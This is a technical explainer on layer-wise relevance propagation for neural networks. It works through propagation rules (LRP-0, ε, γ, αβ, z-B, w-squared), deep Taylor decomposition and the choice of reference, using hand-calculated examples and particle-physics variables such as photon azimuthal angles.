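# Layer-wise relevance propagation, and relevance assigned to variables without physical meaning

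## What layer-wise relevance propagation does, and what counts as a variable without physical meaning

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains the number a neural network outputs for a single input by dividing that number among the input variables, working backwards through the network one layer at a time. Each variable's share is called its relevance, which is positive if the variable raised the output and negative if it lowered it. LRP was first used on images, where the shares form a heatmap over the pixels. Scientists also use it on tables of measurements, where each share belongs to a named quantity. Sometimes a large share goes to a quantity that seems to have no physical meaning, or no connection with what the network predicts, and there is no established term for this.

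In an example from particle physics, Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues (*Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents*, 2025) used a classifier to separate collisions in which a Higgs boson decays into two photons from background collisions that look similar. Each photon has an azimuthal angle, φ, which gives its direction around the beam pipe. ATLAS, the Large Hadron Collider detector that recorded the data, measures φ from an axis that points to the centre of the collider's ring (*Search for anomalies in vector-boson fusion production of the Higgs boson*, 2026). A different axis would shift both angles by the same amount and leave the difference between them unchanged. Only the difference has a physical meaning, so Gendreau-Distler and colleagues replaced the two angles in the inputs with φ₁ − φ₂.

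Suppose they had left the raw angles in and run LRP (they did neither), and that 40% of the score for one collision had gone to φ₁. The angle is a measurement, but a value of 2.0 radians on its own gives no information about whether a Higgs boson was there. The 40% might still be harmless. A classifier that receives raw directions has to learn to ignore the absolute orientation of an event and use the positions of the particles relative to one another, as *On the impact of selected modern deep-learning techniques to the performance* (2020) points out for a similar task. A classifier that had learned this well could rely heavily on φ₁ by using the difference between it and another particle's angle. But the 40% might also come from a classifier that had learned something wrong, or from the explanation method itself.

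### What a network computes

A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes the numbers coming out of the layer below, multiplies each one by a weight, adds the products together and adds one more number, the bias. It then applies a simple function to the sum. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and it goes on to the next layer. In symbols, with $a_j$ for the activations below, $w_{jk}$ for the weights and $b_k$ for the bias, neuron $k$ computes

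$$a_k = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big).$$

A neuron with inputs 2 and 1, weights 1.5 and −1, and a bias of 0.5 computes the sum 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, so its activation is 2.5. If the second input rises to 4, the sum falls to −0.5 and the neuron outputs zero.

The input variables form the first layer and the prediction forms the last. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the predictions fit the data, and these parameters then stay fixed. Even a small network has many of them. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic model with just three variables. The network has hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 neurons, so it uses more than 12,000 weights to forecast three numbers from three numbers. Nobody can work out the reason for a particular forecast by reading that many weights,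 which is why there is demand for methods that summarise them.

### Sensitivity and attribution

Such a summary can describe either sensitivity or attribution. Sensitivity is how much the output would change if an input changed slightly, and the gradient of the output measures it. An attribution divides the output among the inputs according to how much of it each one accounts for. LRP is an attribution method.

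Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, separate the two with a model that fits on one line:

$$f(x) = \sum_p x_p w_p.$$

In a linear model, the natural attribution to input $p$ is the term $x_p w_p$. The sensitivity depends on $w_p$ alone (analysts usually report $|w_p|$ or $w_p^2$), so an input with a large weight and a value of zero has high sensitivity but contributes nothing. The same difference appeared when a real network classified a picture of a scooter. Patches of empty street had high sensitivity, because painting scooter-like shapes there would raise the score for "scooter". LRP assigned the relevance to the scooter itself. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes sensitivity analysis as explaining a "variation" of the function, not its value.

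Sensitivity and attribution did not roughly agree in the Lorenz-63 experiment. Sensitivity peaked near the centre of the system's butterfly-shaped path, where a small change in the first two variables can send the forecast to the other wing. Those variables are close to zero in the same region, and multiplying each input by its gradient, the simplest form of attribution, gave them very small attributions. Higgs and colleagues found correlations of −0.08 to 0.02 between signed sensitivities and signed attributions from the family of methods that includes LRP.

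The two photon angles show what this means for a variable with an arbitrary zero. Let a toy model compute only the difference, $f = \varphi_1 - \varphi_2$, so that the weights are 1 and −1, and move the axis without touching the photons:

| Axis | φ₁ | φ₂ | Output | Attribution to φ₁ | Attribution to φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| turned by 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
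| turned by −1.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | −1.5 |

The collision, the output and both gradients are the same in every row, but the attributions differ. The model behaves as a physicist would want, yet the share of φ₁ can double when the axis is drawn elsewhere. This happens because an attribution is always measured from a reference, an input state that stands for "nothing to explain". Here the reference sets both angles to zero, and the choice of zero is a convention.

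Neither quantity is a causal effect in the world. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that interpreting these causally requires assumptions about how the data arose, which few users state. A high relevance for φ₁ describes the classifier's arithmetic and does not directly support any conclusion about Higgs bosons.

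### The aim of LRP, and conservation

Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). The group, centred on the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and the Technische Universität in Berlin, worked on image classifiers whose output is positive when the network detects, say, a cat, and negative when it does not. They wanted to know which pixels in each image counted as evidence for a cat, which counted as evidence against one, and how strongly. They considered gradients unsuitable for this because the gradient at a point has no direct relation to the function's value there. Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* lists later extensions to recurrent networks, which process sequences, and to methods outside deep learning such as k-means clustering.

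The procedure starts with an ordinary forward pass, which computes every neuron's activation and the network's prediction. It then takes the prediction as the relevance of the output neuron and passes this relevance backwards through the network. It divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, roughly in proportion to what each contributed to that neuron's sum. A neuron that feeds several others receives a share from each, and its relevance is the total of those shares. The formula for the division is called a propagation rule, and there are several.

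What the rules are meant to share is conservation, the requirement that relevance has the same total in every layer. With $R_d^{(l)}$ for the relevance of neuron $d$ in layer $l$, Bach and colleagues write

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(l+1)} = \sum_d R_d^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}.$$

The paper's example is a network of seven neurons, with three inputs, three in the middle and one output. The relevance of the output neuron equals the total relevance of the middle three, which equals the total relevance of the three inputs. If the network outputs 1.5, the relevances of the inputs add up to 1.5.

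This makes relevance easy to read, since the scores are in the units of the prediction and add up to it, but conservation is a weaker guarantee than it looks. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints that many solutions satisfy, and they warned at the outset that a division that conserves the total may not mean anything. To put their counterexample into numbers, suppose a linear model has two terms, 3 and −1, so its output is 2. Assigning each input its own term gives 3 and −1. Splitting the output in proportion to the absolute size of the terms gives 1.5 and 0.5. Both divisions add up to 2, but under the second, an input that lowered the output appears as evidence in its favour. The table of photon angles shows a similar limitation, since every row conserves the total exactly.

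Conservation fixes the total relevance but not how it is distributed. It also requires the method to distribute the whole output, including any part that no input produced, such as a bias.

### Three ways for a variable to lack physical meaning

Relevance describes how a network uses its inputs, not whether those inputs have physical meaning. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) make a similar distinction in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*. They use "interpretability" for understanding how a model reaches its output and "explainability" for mapping that understanding onto what the field already knows, and they consider interpretability without explainability fairly common. This is often the case for an LRP score on a variable with no obvious physical meaning. A physicist may understand how the score was calculated but be unable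 to connect it to known physics. This can happen in three different situations.

In the first case, the variable has no physical meaning by itself. Examples include the raw azimuthal angle and any other coordinate with an arbitrary origin. Padding is another example: if a network takes sixty particle tracks and an event has only twelve, zeros fill the empty slots. A single component of a transform also belongs here. A Fourier transform describes an oscillation by a cosine part and a sine part, and changing the start time shifts strength from one to the other, so only the pair has a stable meaning. A network can properly depend on such a variable, as the toy model above depends on φ₁. The fix is to describe the inputs differently, by combining the components or replacing them with a physically meaningful quantity. Whether a variable is meaningful also depends on the question, since the raw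 angle is the most meaningful number in the table for a technician looking for a faulty patch of the detector.

In the second case, the variable refers to something real but unrelated to the target, such as the outdoor temperature at the time of a collision. A network may still use the variable because it helps remove noise from another input (making it a suppressor variable), or because a confounder that influences both the variable and the target has created a misleading association between them in the data. Here a high relevance can accurately describe what the network does, and the training data is what needs examining. Many scientists want explanations to lead to this kind of discovery. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) give as one reason for interpreting models that researchers need to know whether predictions rest on meaningful patterns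 or on artifacts and biases in the data.

In the third case the model's output does not depend on the variable, so the variable's score comes from the method. One of the standard axioms for attribution that Sarpong and Commey list is that such a variable should get exactly zero relevance. LRP does not guarantee this. Bach and colleagues present some ways of dividing a linear model's output among its inputs as more plausible than their counterexample. One of these gives each of the $V$ inputs its own term plus an equal share of the bias $b$, which is $b/V$. An input with a weight of zero therefore still gets $b/V$, or 0.5 if the bias is 4 and there are eight inputs.

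The effect can be far larger. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, arranged four pictures in a grid and gave each its own classification head, with no working connection to the other three. They then inserted an extra layer in which one new neuron added up the activations from the disconnected pictures and another did so with the opposite sign. The two cancel one layer later, so the rebuilt network computes the same function as the original. A propagation rule that sends relevance only along positive contributions does not account for the cancellation, and it moved nearly all the relevance onto pictures that could not affect the output. Rao and colleagues designed this network to make the rule fail, so the result shows that such scores are possible, but not how common they are in networks trained for a real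 task. Where the problem does occur, the remedy is to change the rule or the attribution method rather than retrain the network, because the function the network computes is not at fault.

These cases can overlap (a network may ignore a padded slot, for instance), and you can't tell from the score which of them holds. The 40% on φ₁ could have any of three explanations, each with a different remedy. If the classifier is computing the difference between the angles, the score belongs to half of a sensible quantity, and the physicist should rewrite the inputs. If it is using the absolute direction, the physicist should repair the training sample. Gendreau-Distler and colleagues took their Higgs events from simulation and their background events from real collisions, so if the real detector had a less sensitive region that the simulation lacked, the raw angle would help to tell simulated events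 from real ones, and a classifier could learn to use it. If the output does not respond to φ₁ at all, the physicist should switch to another propagation rule.

A published case is about as hard to interpret. In *FAIR AI Models in High Energy Physics* (2022), LRP assigned high relevance to a tag for the quality of track reconstruction, although the tag had almost the same distribution in both classes of particle jet. Masking the tag worsened the trained network's performance, so the network depended on it. But when retrained without the tag and other redundant inputs, the network separated the classes about as well as before.

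## Computing relevance by hand

LRP uses only the weights of a trained network and the activations from one forward pass, so a small case takes no more than pencil and paper. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units, one output and no biases:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(0.5\,x_1 + x_2), \qquad f = 2h_1 + h_2.$$

Because the second input, x₂, lowers h₁ and raises h₂, some standard propagation rules treat it as contributing for the output and others as contributing against it.

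### Forward pass, choice of output, backward pass

The first step is to run the forward pass, because LRP uses all of its values later. With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the hidden units have activations h₁ = 2 − 1 = 1 and h₂ = 1 + 1 = 2, and the output is 2·1 + 2 = 4.

Next, the user chooses which number to explain. This network has only one output, but a classifier has a score for each class, and a final function called the softmax usually converts the scores into probabilities. Samek, Arras and colleagues start from the score before the softmax in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) also starts from the value before the final function, because a sigmoid (the two-class counterpart of the softmax) outputs 0.5 when its input is zero. Starting from the probability would mean distributing 0.5 as relevance even when the score favored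 neither class. The user can also explain the score of a class that the network did not choose, or the difference between two scores. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain the difference between a language model's scores for two forms of a verb in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*.

The backward pass starts at the output, whose relevance here is 4. Under the simplest rule, LRP-0, neuron $j$ in the lower layer receives

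$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\,R_k, \qquad z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k.$$

The product $a_j w_{jk}$ is neuron $j$'s contribution to the sum $z_k$ of neuron $k$ in the layer above. Dividing it by $z_k$ gives the fraction of the sum that came from $j$, and multiplying that fraction by $R_k$ gives the relevance $j$ receives from $k$. Summing over $k$ gives the total relevance $j$ receives from all the neurons it feeds.

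At the output, h₁ contributed 2·1 = 2 and h₂ contributed 1·2 = 2, so each receives half of the 4. One layer down, the figures are:

| Hidden unit | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Sum | Relevance to pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| h₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The input x₁ contributes 2 to h₁, and x₂ cancels half of that by contributing −1, leaving a sum of 1. The relevance of h₁ is 2, so x₁ receives 2/1 × 2 = 4 and x₂ receives −1/1 × 2 = −2. Each input also receives 1 from h₂. The totals are 5 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, which add up to the output of 4, although x₁ alone receives more than that.

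A bias complicates this because it receives a share of the relevance but has no input to pass it to. Bach and colleagues show that a neuron under LRP-0 passes on the fraction $1 - b_k/z_k$ of its relevance. A neuron whose sum of 2.5 includes a bias of 0.5 passes on 80%. If the bias were −0.5, the sum would be 1.5 and the inputs would receive 133%, so a negative bias adds relevance. Conservation is therefore only approximate in most real networks. Arras and colleagues use this to check the software by setting every bias to zero, in which case the relevances should add up to exactly the output.

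### LRP-ε, LRP-γ and LRP-αβ

The other rules change the fractions. To compare them fairly, we keep LRP-0 for the output layer, so that h₁ and h₂ always have relevance 2, and change only the rule for the first layer.

LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k.$$

Bach and colleagues introduced the ε term because the fractions in LRP-0 can grow without limit when contributions nearly cancel and $z_k$ is close to zero. The sign function makes ε always move the denominator away from zero. With ε = 0.25, the denominators for h₁ and h₂ become 1.25 and 2.25. The first input receives 3.2 + 0.89 = 4.09 and the second −1.6 + 0.89 = −0.71. These add up to 3.38, so ε has absorbed the remaining 0.62. It takes 20% of the relevance of h₁ but only 11% of that of h₂, because ε is larger relative to the smaller sum. Samek and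 colleagues describe the rule's purpose as removing relevance where the contributions to a neuron are weak or contradictory.

LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive connections. With $w^+$ for the positive part of a weight (the weight itself if positive, otherwise zero), the rule is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_l a_l\,(w_{lk} + \gamma w_{lk}^+) + b_k + \gamma b_k^+}\,R_k.$$

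At γ = 0 this is LRP-0. At γ = 1 every positive weight counts double. The contributions to h₁ become 4 and −1, which sum to 3, so x₁ receives 2.67 and x₂ receives −0.67. Both contributions to h₂ double, so its relevance is split as before. The totals are 3.67 for x₁ and 0.33 for x₂. The total for x₂ changes from negative to positive at γ = 0.5, where it is exactly zero. Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*, the documentation of a software package, gives a default γ of 0.25, at which x₂ still scores −0.33.

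LRP-αβ separates the positive contributions from the negative ones and divides relevance within each group:

$$R_j = \sum_k \left(\alpha\,\frac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_l (a_l w_{lk})^+ + b_k^+} - \beta\,\frac{(a_j w_{jk})^-}{\sum_l (a_l w_{lk})^- + b_k^-}\right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1.$$

Here the superscript minus keeps negative values and sets positive ones to zero. The positive contributors share α times the neuron's relevance, and the negative contributors share −β times it. Bach and colleagues wrote the formula with a plus sign and required α + β = 1, so their β has the opposite sign to the one in later papers. Its sign may need to be changed when a value is copied from one paper to another.

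With α = 1 and β = 0, usually written α1β0, negative contributions receive no relevance. All the relevance of h₁ goes to x₁, and h₂ divides its relevance equally, so the totals are 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. This rule can be interpreted as a random walk, and *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) notes that it is the same rule as Excitation Backprop, a separate method based on such a walk. A walker starts at the output and steps down to each neuron with probability proportional to its positive contribution. It goes to h₁ or h₂ with equal chance, always continues from h₁ to x₁, and chooses evenly between the inputs from h₂. It therefore ends at x₁ with probability 0.75 and at x₂ with probability 0.25, and multiplying these by the output of 4 gives 3 and 1 again.

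The defaults in Julia-XAI, α = 2 and β = 1, do not conserve relevance throughout this network. They do conserve it at h₁, which receives 2 and passes 4 to x₁ and −2 to x₂. But h₂ has no negative contributions, so it receives 2 and passes down 4. The inputs end up with 6 and 0, a total of 6 for an output of 4. When β is above zero, the condition α − β = 1 guarantees conservation only where a neuron has contributions of both signs.

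### Rules for the input layer

ReLU activations are never negative, but a network's inputs often are, or they lie in a known range, as pixel brightness does. Samek and colleagues list two rules that account for these differences and apply only to the first layer.

The z-B rule is for inputs with a known minimum $l_i$ and maximum $h_i$ (a bound, not a hidden unit):

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_m q_{mj}}\,R_j, \qquad q_{ij} = (x_i - l_i)\,w_{ij}^+ + (h_i - x_i)\,|w_{ij}^-|.$$

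The quantity $q_{ij}$ measures how far an input's contribution lies above the lowest value it could have taken. The contribution is lowest at the input's minimum if the weight is positive, and at its maximum if the weight is negative. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 3. The second input contributed −1 to h₁ but could have contributed −3, so its $q_{ij}$ is +2, the same as for x₁. Each input receives 1 from h₁ and 1 from h₂, for totals of 2 and 2. If the range is 0 to 5 instead, the totals become 1.67 and 2.33, although neither the network nor the measurement has changed.

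The w-squared rule is for inputs with no bounds, and it divides relevance by the weights alone:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_m w_{mj}^2}\,R_j.$$

The weights into h₁ are 1 and −1, so the inputs share its relevance equally. The weights into h₂ are 0.5 and 1, with squares 0.25 and 1, so x₁ receives a fifth of h₂'s relevance. The totals are 1.4 for x₁ and 2.6 for x₂. Since the fractions do not depend on the input values, even an input of zero receives a share. The flat rule ignores the weights as well as the input values and splits each neuron's relevance equally, so each input receives 2.

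| Rule in the first layer | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.25 | 4.09 | −0.71 | 3.38 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | 4.33 | −0.33 | 4 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 3.67 | 0.33 | 4 |
| LRP-αβ, α1β0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| LRP-αβ, α2β1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| z-B, range 0 to 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| w-squared | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4 |

The rows all explain the same output of the same network. If x₂ were a variable that nobody could interpret, it would count against the prediction under LRP-0 and account for most of it under the w-squared rule. Setting x₂ to zero raises the output from 4 to 5, which agrees with its LRP-0 score of −1. But setting x₁ to zero lowers the output from 4 to 1, a fall of 3, while its LRP-0 score is 5. The two effects, 3 and −1, add up to 2, so no rule that conserves a total of 4 could match both. Higgs and colleagues treat the rule for each layer as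 a design choice that the user should justify, and the next section discusses how to make that choice.

### LRP-0 as input times gradient

A tutorial from TU Berlin breaks the calculation for LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ into four steps that are easy to program. For LRP-0 in the first layer of the example, they are:

1. Compute the sums $z_k$ of the hidden units, which are 1 and 2.
2. Divide each unit's relevance by its sum, $s_k = R_k/z_k$, which gives 2 and 1.
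3. Send these ratios back through the weights, $c_j = \sum_k w_{jk}s_k$. This gives 1·2 + 0.5·1 = 2.5 for x₁ and −1·2 + 1·1 = −1 for x₂.
4. Multiply by the inputs, $R_j = a_j c_j$, which gives 5 and −1.

The numbers from the third step, 2.5 and −1, are the gradient of the output with respect to x₁ and x₂, so LRP-0 has multiplied each input by its gradient. Raising x₁ by 0.1 raises h₁ by 0.1 and h₂ by 0.05, so the output rises by 0.25. Raising x₂ by 0.1 lowers h₁ by 0.1 and raises h₂ by 0.1, so the output falls by 0.1.

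This holds for any ReLU network that uses LRP-0 throughout, and the proof works down from the top. Suppose that in some layer the relevance of every neuron equals its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, $R_k = a_k\,\partial f/\partial a_k$. This is true at the output, where the gradient of $f$ with respect to itself is 1. An active ReLU has $a_k = z_k$, so dividing $R_k$ by $z_k$ leaves just the gradient. The rule then gives the layer below

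$$R_j = a_j \sum_{k\ \text{active}} w_{jk}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k} = a_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j},$$

where the last step is the chain rule of calculus. An inactive ReLU has no relevance to pass down, and its gradient is zero, so it changes neither side. The same relation therefore holds one layer lower, and so on down to the inputs.

The equality still holds when the network has biases, as long as the denominator includes them, as *Not Just a Black Box* specifies, but conservation does not. Without biases, the relevances add up because doubling both inputs doubles the output (here from 4 to 8), and for such a function the products of inputs and gradients always sum to the function's value. Sarpong and Commey state that input times gradient adds up to the output only when the model is linear. That condition is too narrow, because the worked network is not linear and its relevances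 still sum to its output (5 − 1 = 4).

The type of activation function matters more. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves the equivalence for networks whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU. With other functions, LRP uses the ratio of a neuron's output to its input, which is the function's average slope between zero and that input, while the gradient uses the slope at the input itself. For tanh, an S-shaped function, the ratio at an input of 2 is 0.48 and the slope is 0.07, so the two methods can give very different results.

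Because of this equivalence, LRP-0 has the same weaknesses as the gradient. In deep networks the gradient often changes abruptly between neighbouring inputs, a problem known as shattered gradients, and Samek and colleagues warn that this makes LRP-0 explanations noisy. The other rules are meant to improve on LRP-0, and they need their own justification.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

The main attempt at one is deep Taylor decomposition. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point by a straight-line formula. If the chosen point $\tilde{x}$ is a root, meaning that $f(\tilde{x}) = 0$, the expansion divides the output among the inputs:

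$$f(x) \approx \sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\bigg|_{\tilde{x}}\,(x_p - \tilde{x}_p).$$

Each term is the attribution to one input, measured from its value at the root point. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, illustrate this with a building detector. A good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred out, so that only the building's pixels differ. Such a point is hard to find for a whole network. The search may fail, and the nearest root may look identical to the original picture, since tiny changes to the pixels can make a network misclassify an image. Montavon and colleagues therefore expand one neuron at a time.

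They treat the relevance of neuron $k$ as its activation times a constant, $R_k = a_k c_k$. In the example, h₁ has activation 1 and relevance 2, so its constant is 2. While the neuron is active, its activation is a plain weighted sum, and an expansion around a root point $\tilde{a}$ is exact:

$$R_k = \sum_j (a_j - \tilde{a}_j)\,w_{jk}\,c_k.$$

The term for $j$ is the relevance that neuron $j$ receives. A propagation rule then amounts to a choice of root point. For h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the candidates are all the points where x₁ equals x₂:

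| Rule | Root point for h₁ | x₁ receives from h₁ | x₂ receives from h₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 4 | −2 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (0.67, 0.67) | 2.67 | −0.67 |
| α1β0 | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| w-squared | (1.5, 1.5) | 1 | 1 |

The w-squared rule uses the root nearest to the actual input (2, 1). The α1β0 rule uses the root reached by lowering only the inputs with positive weights, so x₂ stays at 1 and receives no relevance. LRP-ε fits the scheme less well because its reference point is not a root. Samek and colleagues place this point at a fraction ε/(a + ε) of the actual input, where a is the neuron's activation. For h₁ that is a fifth of the input, or (0.4, 0.2), where h₁ still equals 0.2. Multiplying this by the constant 2 gives 0.4 of unexplained relevance, which is exactly the amount ε absorbed from h₁.

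The deep Taylor view shows that the LRP rules it covers use a second point besides the input, usually a different one for each neuron. Bach and colleagues had presented the absence of such a point as a difference between LRP and Taylor methods. The section on scores that the method creates covers how these hidden reference points affect physical variables.

### How much the root point leaves open

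The algebra allows points other than the four in the table. At the root (r, r), x₁ receives 2(2 − r) from h₁ and x₂ receives 2(r − 1), which add up to 2 for every r. For example, r = 10 gives −16 and 18. An analyst can give x₂ any share by choosing a suitable r.

Montavon and colleagues call a heatmap consistent if it conserves the total and contains no negative values. They point out that two absurd heatmaps qualify, one that spreads the output evenly over the image and one that puts all of it on the first pixel. For h₁, every root with r between 1 and 2 satisfies both requirements. Montavon and colleagues also prefer a root close to the input and within the range of possible values, but this is only advice, and the α1β0 rule itself does not use the nearest root.

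Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, extend the objection to deep networks, where it is more serious. They prove that if the root points stay fixed while the input moves slightly, the procedure reduces to the gradient multiplied by the distance from the root, so the layered construction adds nothing. If the root points move with the input, their movement affects the derivatives in the layers below. Someone who can design that movement freely can obtain any explanation and justify it by the theory. Practical rules avoid computing this effect by treating $c_k$ as constant. In the worked network, this is correct wherever both hidden units are active, because LRP-0 in the output layer fixes the constants at 2 and 1. Sixt and Landgraf argue that in deeper networks it can be correct only if the root stays in the region around the input where the gradient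 does not change.

They checked whether the roots stay there, using a network with three layers of ten units and 1,000 random inputs. For γ = 1, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, although the theory requires all of them to. Nearly 14% gave the same network output as the input, so the distance between the two points could not explain the output. None of the four rules they tested met the requirement. They used random weights because they needed only one counterexample, so the percentages don't show how often the roots would fail in trained networks.

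Their other experiment is more worrying for users, because it concerns α1β0, the rule for hidden layers that deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to support. They trained a network to answer questions about pictures of simple objects and compared heatmaps for 1,000 cases. The heatmap for a wrong answer looked the same as the one for the right answer. So a rule can have a derivation and still not explain why the network gave one answer rather than another.

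Sixt and Landgraf conclude that there is no principled way to pick the roots, and I see no good reply in the later literature. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) still lists the root point and the distribution of the bias as choices for the user.

 

The theory still shows that, for a single ReLU neuron, any rule with a true root point divides the relevance exactly, leaving no remainder that the user can't calculate. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) cautions that this exactness is lost where activations interact nonlinearly, for instance when a network multiplies two of them. The theory also gives a reason to match a rule to the values its inputs can take. The w-squared rule puts the root for h₂ at (1.2, −0.6), which is an impossible reference if x₂ is a mass or a brightness. The z-B rule with a range of 0 to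 3 puts it at (0, 0), inside the permitted range. Most importantly, the theory lets a user work out the reference behind a score and judge whether a comparison with it makes sense.

Deep Taylor decomposition covers only the α1β0 version of LRP-αβ. *Playing the Network Backward* derives the rest by treating the backward pass as a game between two players, who move down from the output and decide at each neuron whether to stop and which neuron to visit next. The relevance of an input depends on how much weight their paths give it. When both play optimally, one version of the game reproduces the gradient and another reproduces LRP-αβ for every permitted α and β, with the logarithm of ε as the payoff for stopping early. The analyst still has to choose α and β, because they are settings of the game.

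## Choosing rules for a network and an output

Before the backward pass, an LRP user has to choose which number to explain, which rule to apply in each layer, and how to treat any part of the network that is not a weighted sum. Each choice can change which input variables score high.

### Which output to explain

For a classifier, the usual choice is the class score before the softmax. If a network has two classes and one score, a score of zero means that it favours neither, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes LRP as explaining predictions relative to this state of maximum uncertainty. With several classes, a single score has no natural zero, because adding 10 to every score leaves every softmax probability unchanged. The difference between two scores doesn't have this problem:

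$$s_a - s_b = \log\frac{p_a}{p_b}.$$

A user who wants to know why the network chose "cat" and not "dog" should therefore explain the difference between the two scores. The user can run LRP for each class and subtract the heatmaps, or merge the two output neurons into one whose weights are the differences between theirs. The results agree under LRP-0 but can differ under LRP-γ, which boosts positive weights. A feature with weights of 2 for "cat" and 3 for "dog" gets the boost in both separate heatmaps but not after merging, when its weight is −1. Subtraction can also show that a rule is unsuitable. If both heatmaps have the same shape, as Sixt and Landgraf found with α1β0, their difference contains little information about the choice, and the user needs another rule.

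In regression, the network predicts a quantity with a unit, and no output value represents indecision, so the user has to ask what the prediction is relative to. Suppose the output of 4 from the worked network is a temperature in degrees Celsius, with LRP-0 relevances of 5 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Converting the output to kelvins adds a bias of 273.15. If the rule assigns relevance to the bias, the inputs keep 5 and −1, and the bias receives 273.15. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) points out that leaving biases out of the rule guarantees conservation. But the inputs' relevances would then have to sum to 277.15, so they would become 346.4 and −69.3 for the same forecast.

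Zero degrees is rarely an interesting comparison. Suppose that on a typical day the inputs are 3 and 0.5, for which the network predicts 7 degrees. We then want to explain why today's forecast is 3 degrees lower. Both hidden units are active at both points, so the network computes 2.5x₁ − x₂ throughout. The change in x₁ accounts for 2.5 × (2 − 3) = −2.5 degrees and the change in x₂ for −0.5. So x₁, which explained the warmth relative to zero, is also the main reason the forecast is colder than on a typical day.

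To measure relevance from typical input values, the user has to feed in each input's deviation from its typical value and correct the first-layer biases to match. Subtracting a constant from the output would not have the same effect, because the bias would absorb it. Many networks for tabular data already take standardised inputs, so LRP-0 measures their relevance from the training average whether or not the user intended it. Higgs and colleagues call LRP an implicit-baseline method because it has a reference that nobody states. The relevance shares add up to the exact difference in output between the input and the reference only if both lie in a region where the network is linear.

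### A rule for each group of layers

A composite strategy assigns different rules to different depths. For an image classifier, a common one uses LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the layers near the output, LRP-γ or α1β0 in the lower convolutional layers, and a special rule such as z-B at the pixels. LRP-0 stays close to the function that the network computes, which helps near the output, but its noise accumulates in lower layers. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) perturbed the input images of VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, by a barely measurable amount (a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵). The LRP-0 heatmap changed by 1.5%, and those of the other rules by 0.06% to 0.11%.

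*Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* gives another reason to use γ in the lower layers: larger values bring relevances closer to Shapley values. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input is added, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added. In the worked network, with absent inputs set to zero, x₁ adds 5 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 4. x₂ adds 1 or −1, so its Shapley value is 0. LRP-0 gives 5 and −1, and γ = 0.5 gives exactly 4 and 0. But γ = 1 gives 3.67 and 0.33, and the relevances approach 3 and 1 as γ grows further. Raising γ therefore helps only up to a value that depends on the network and the input.

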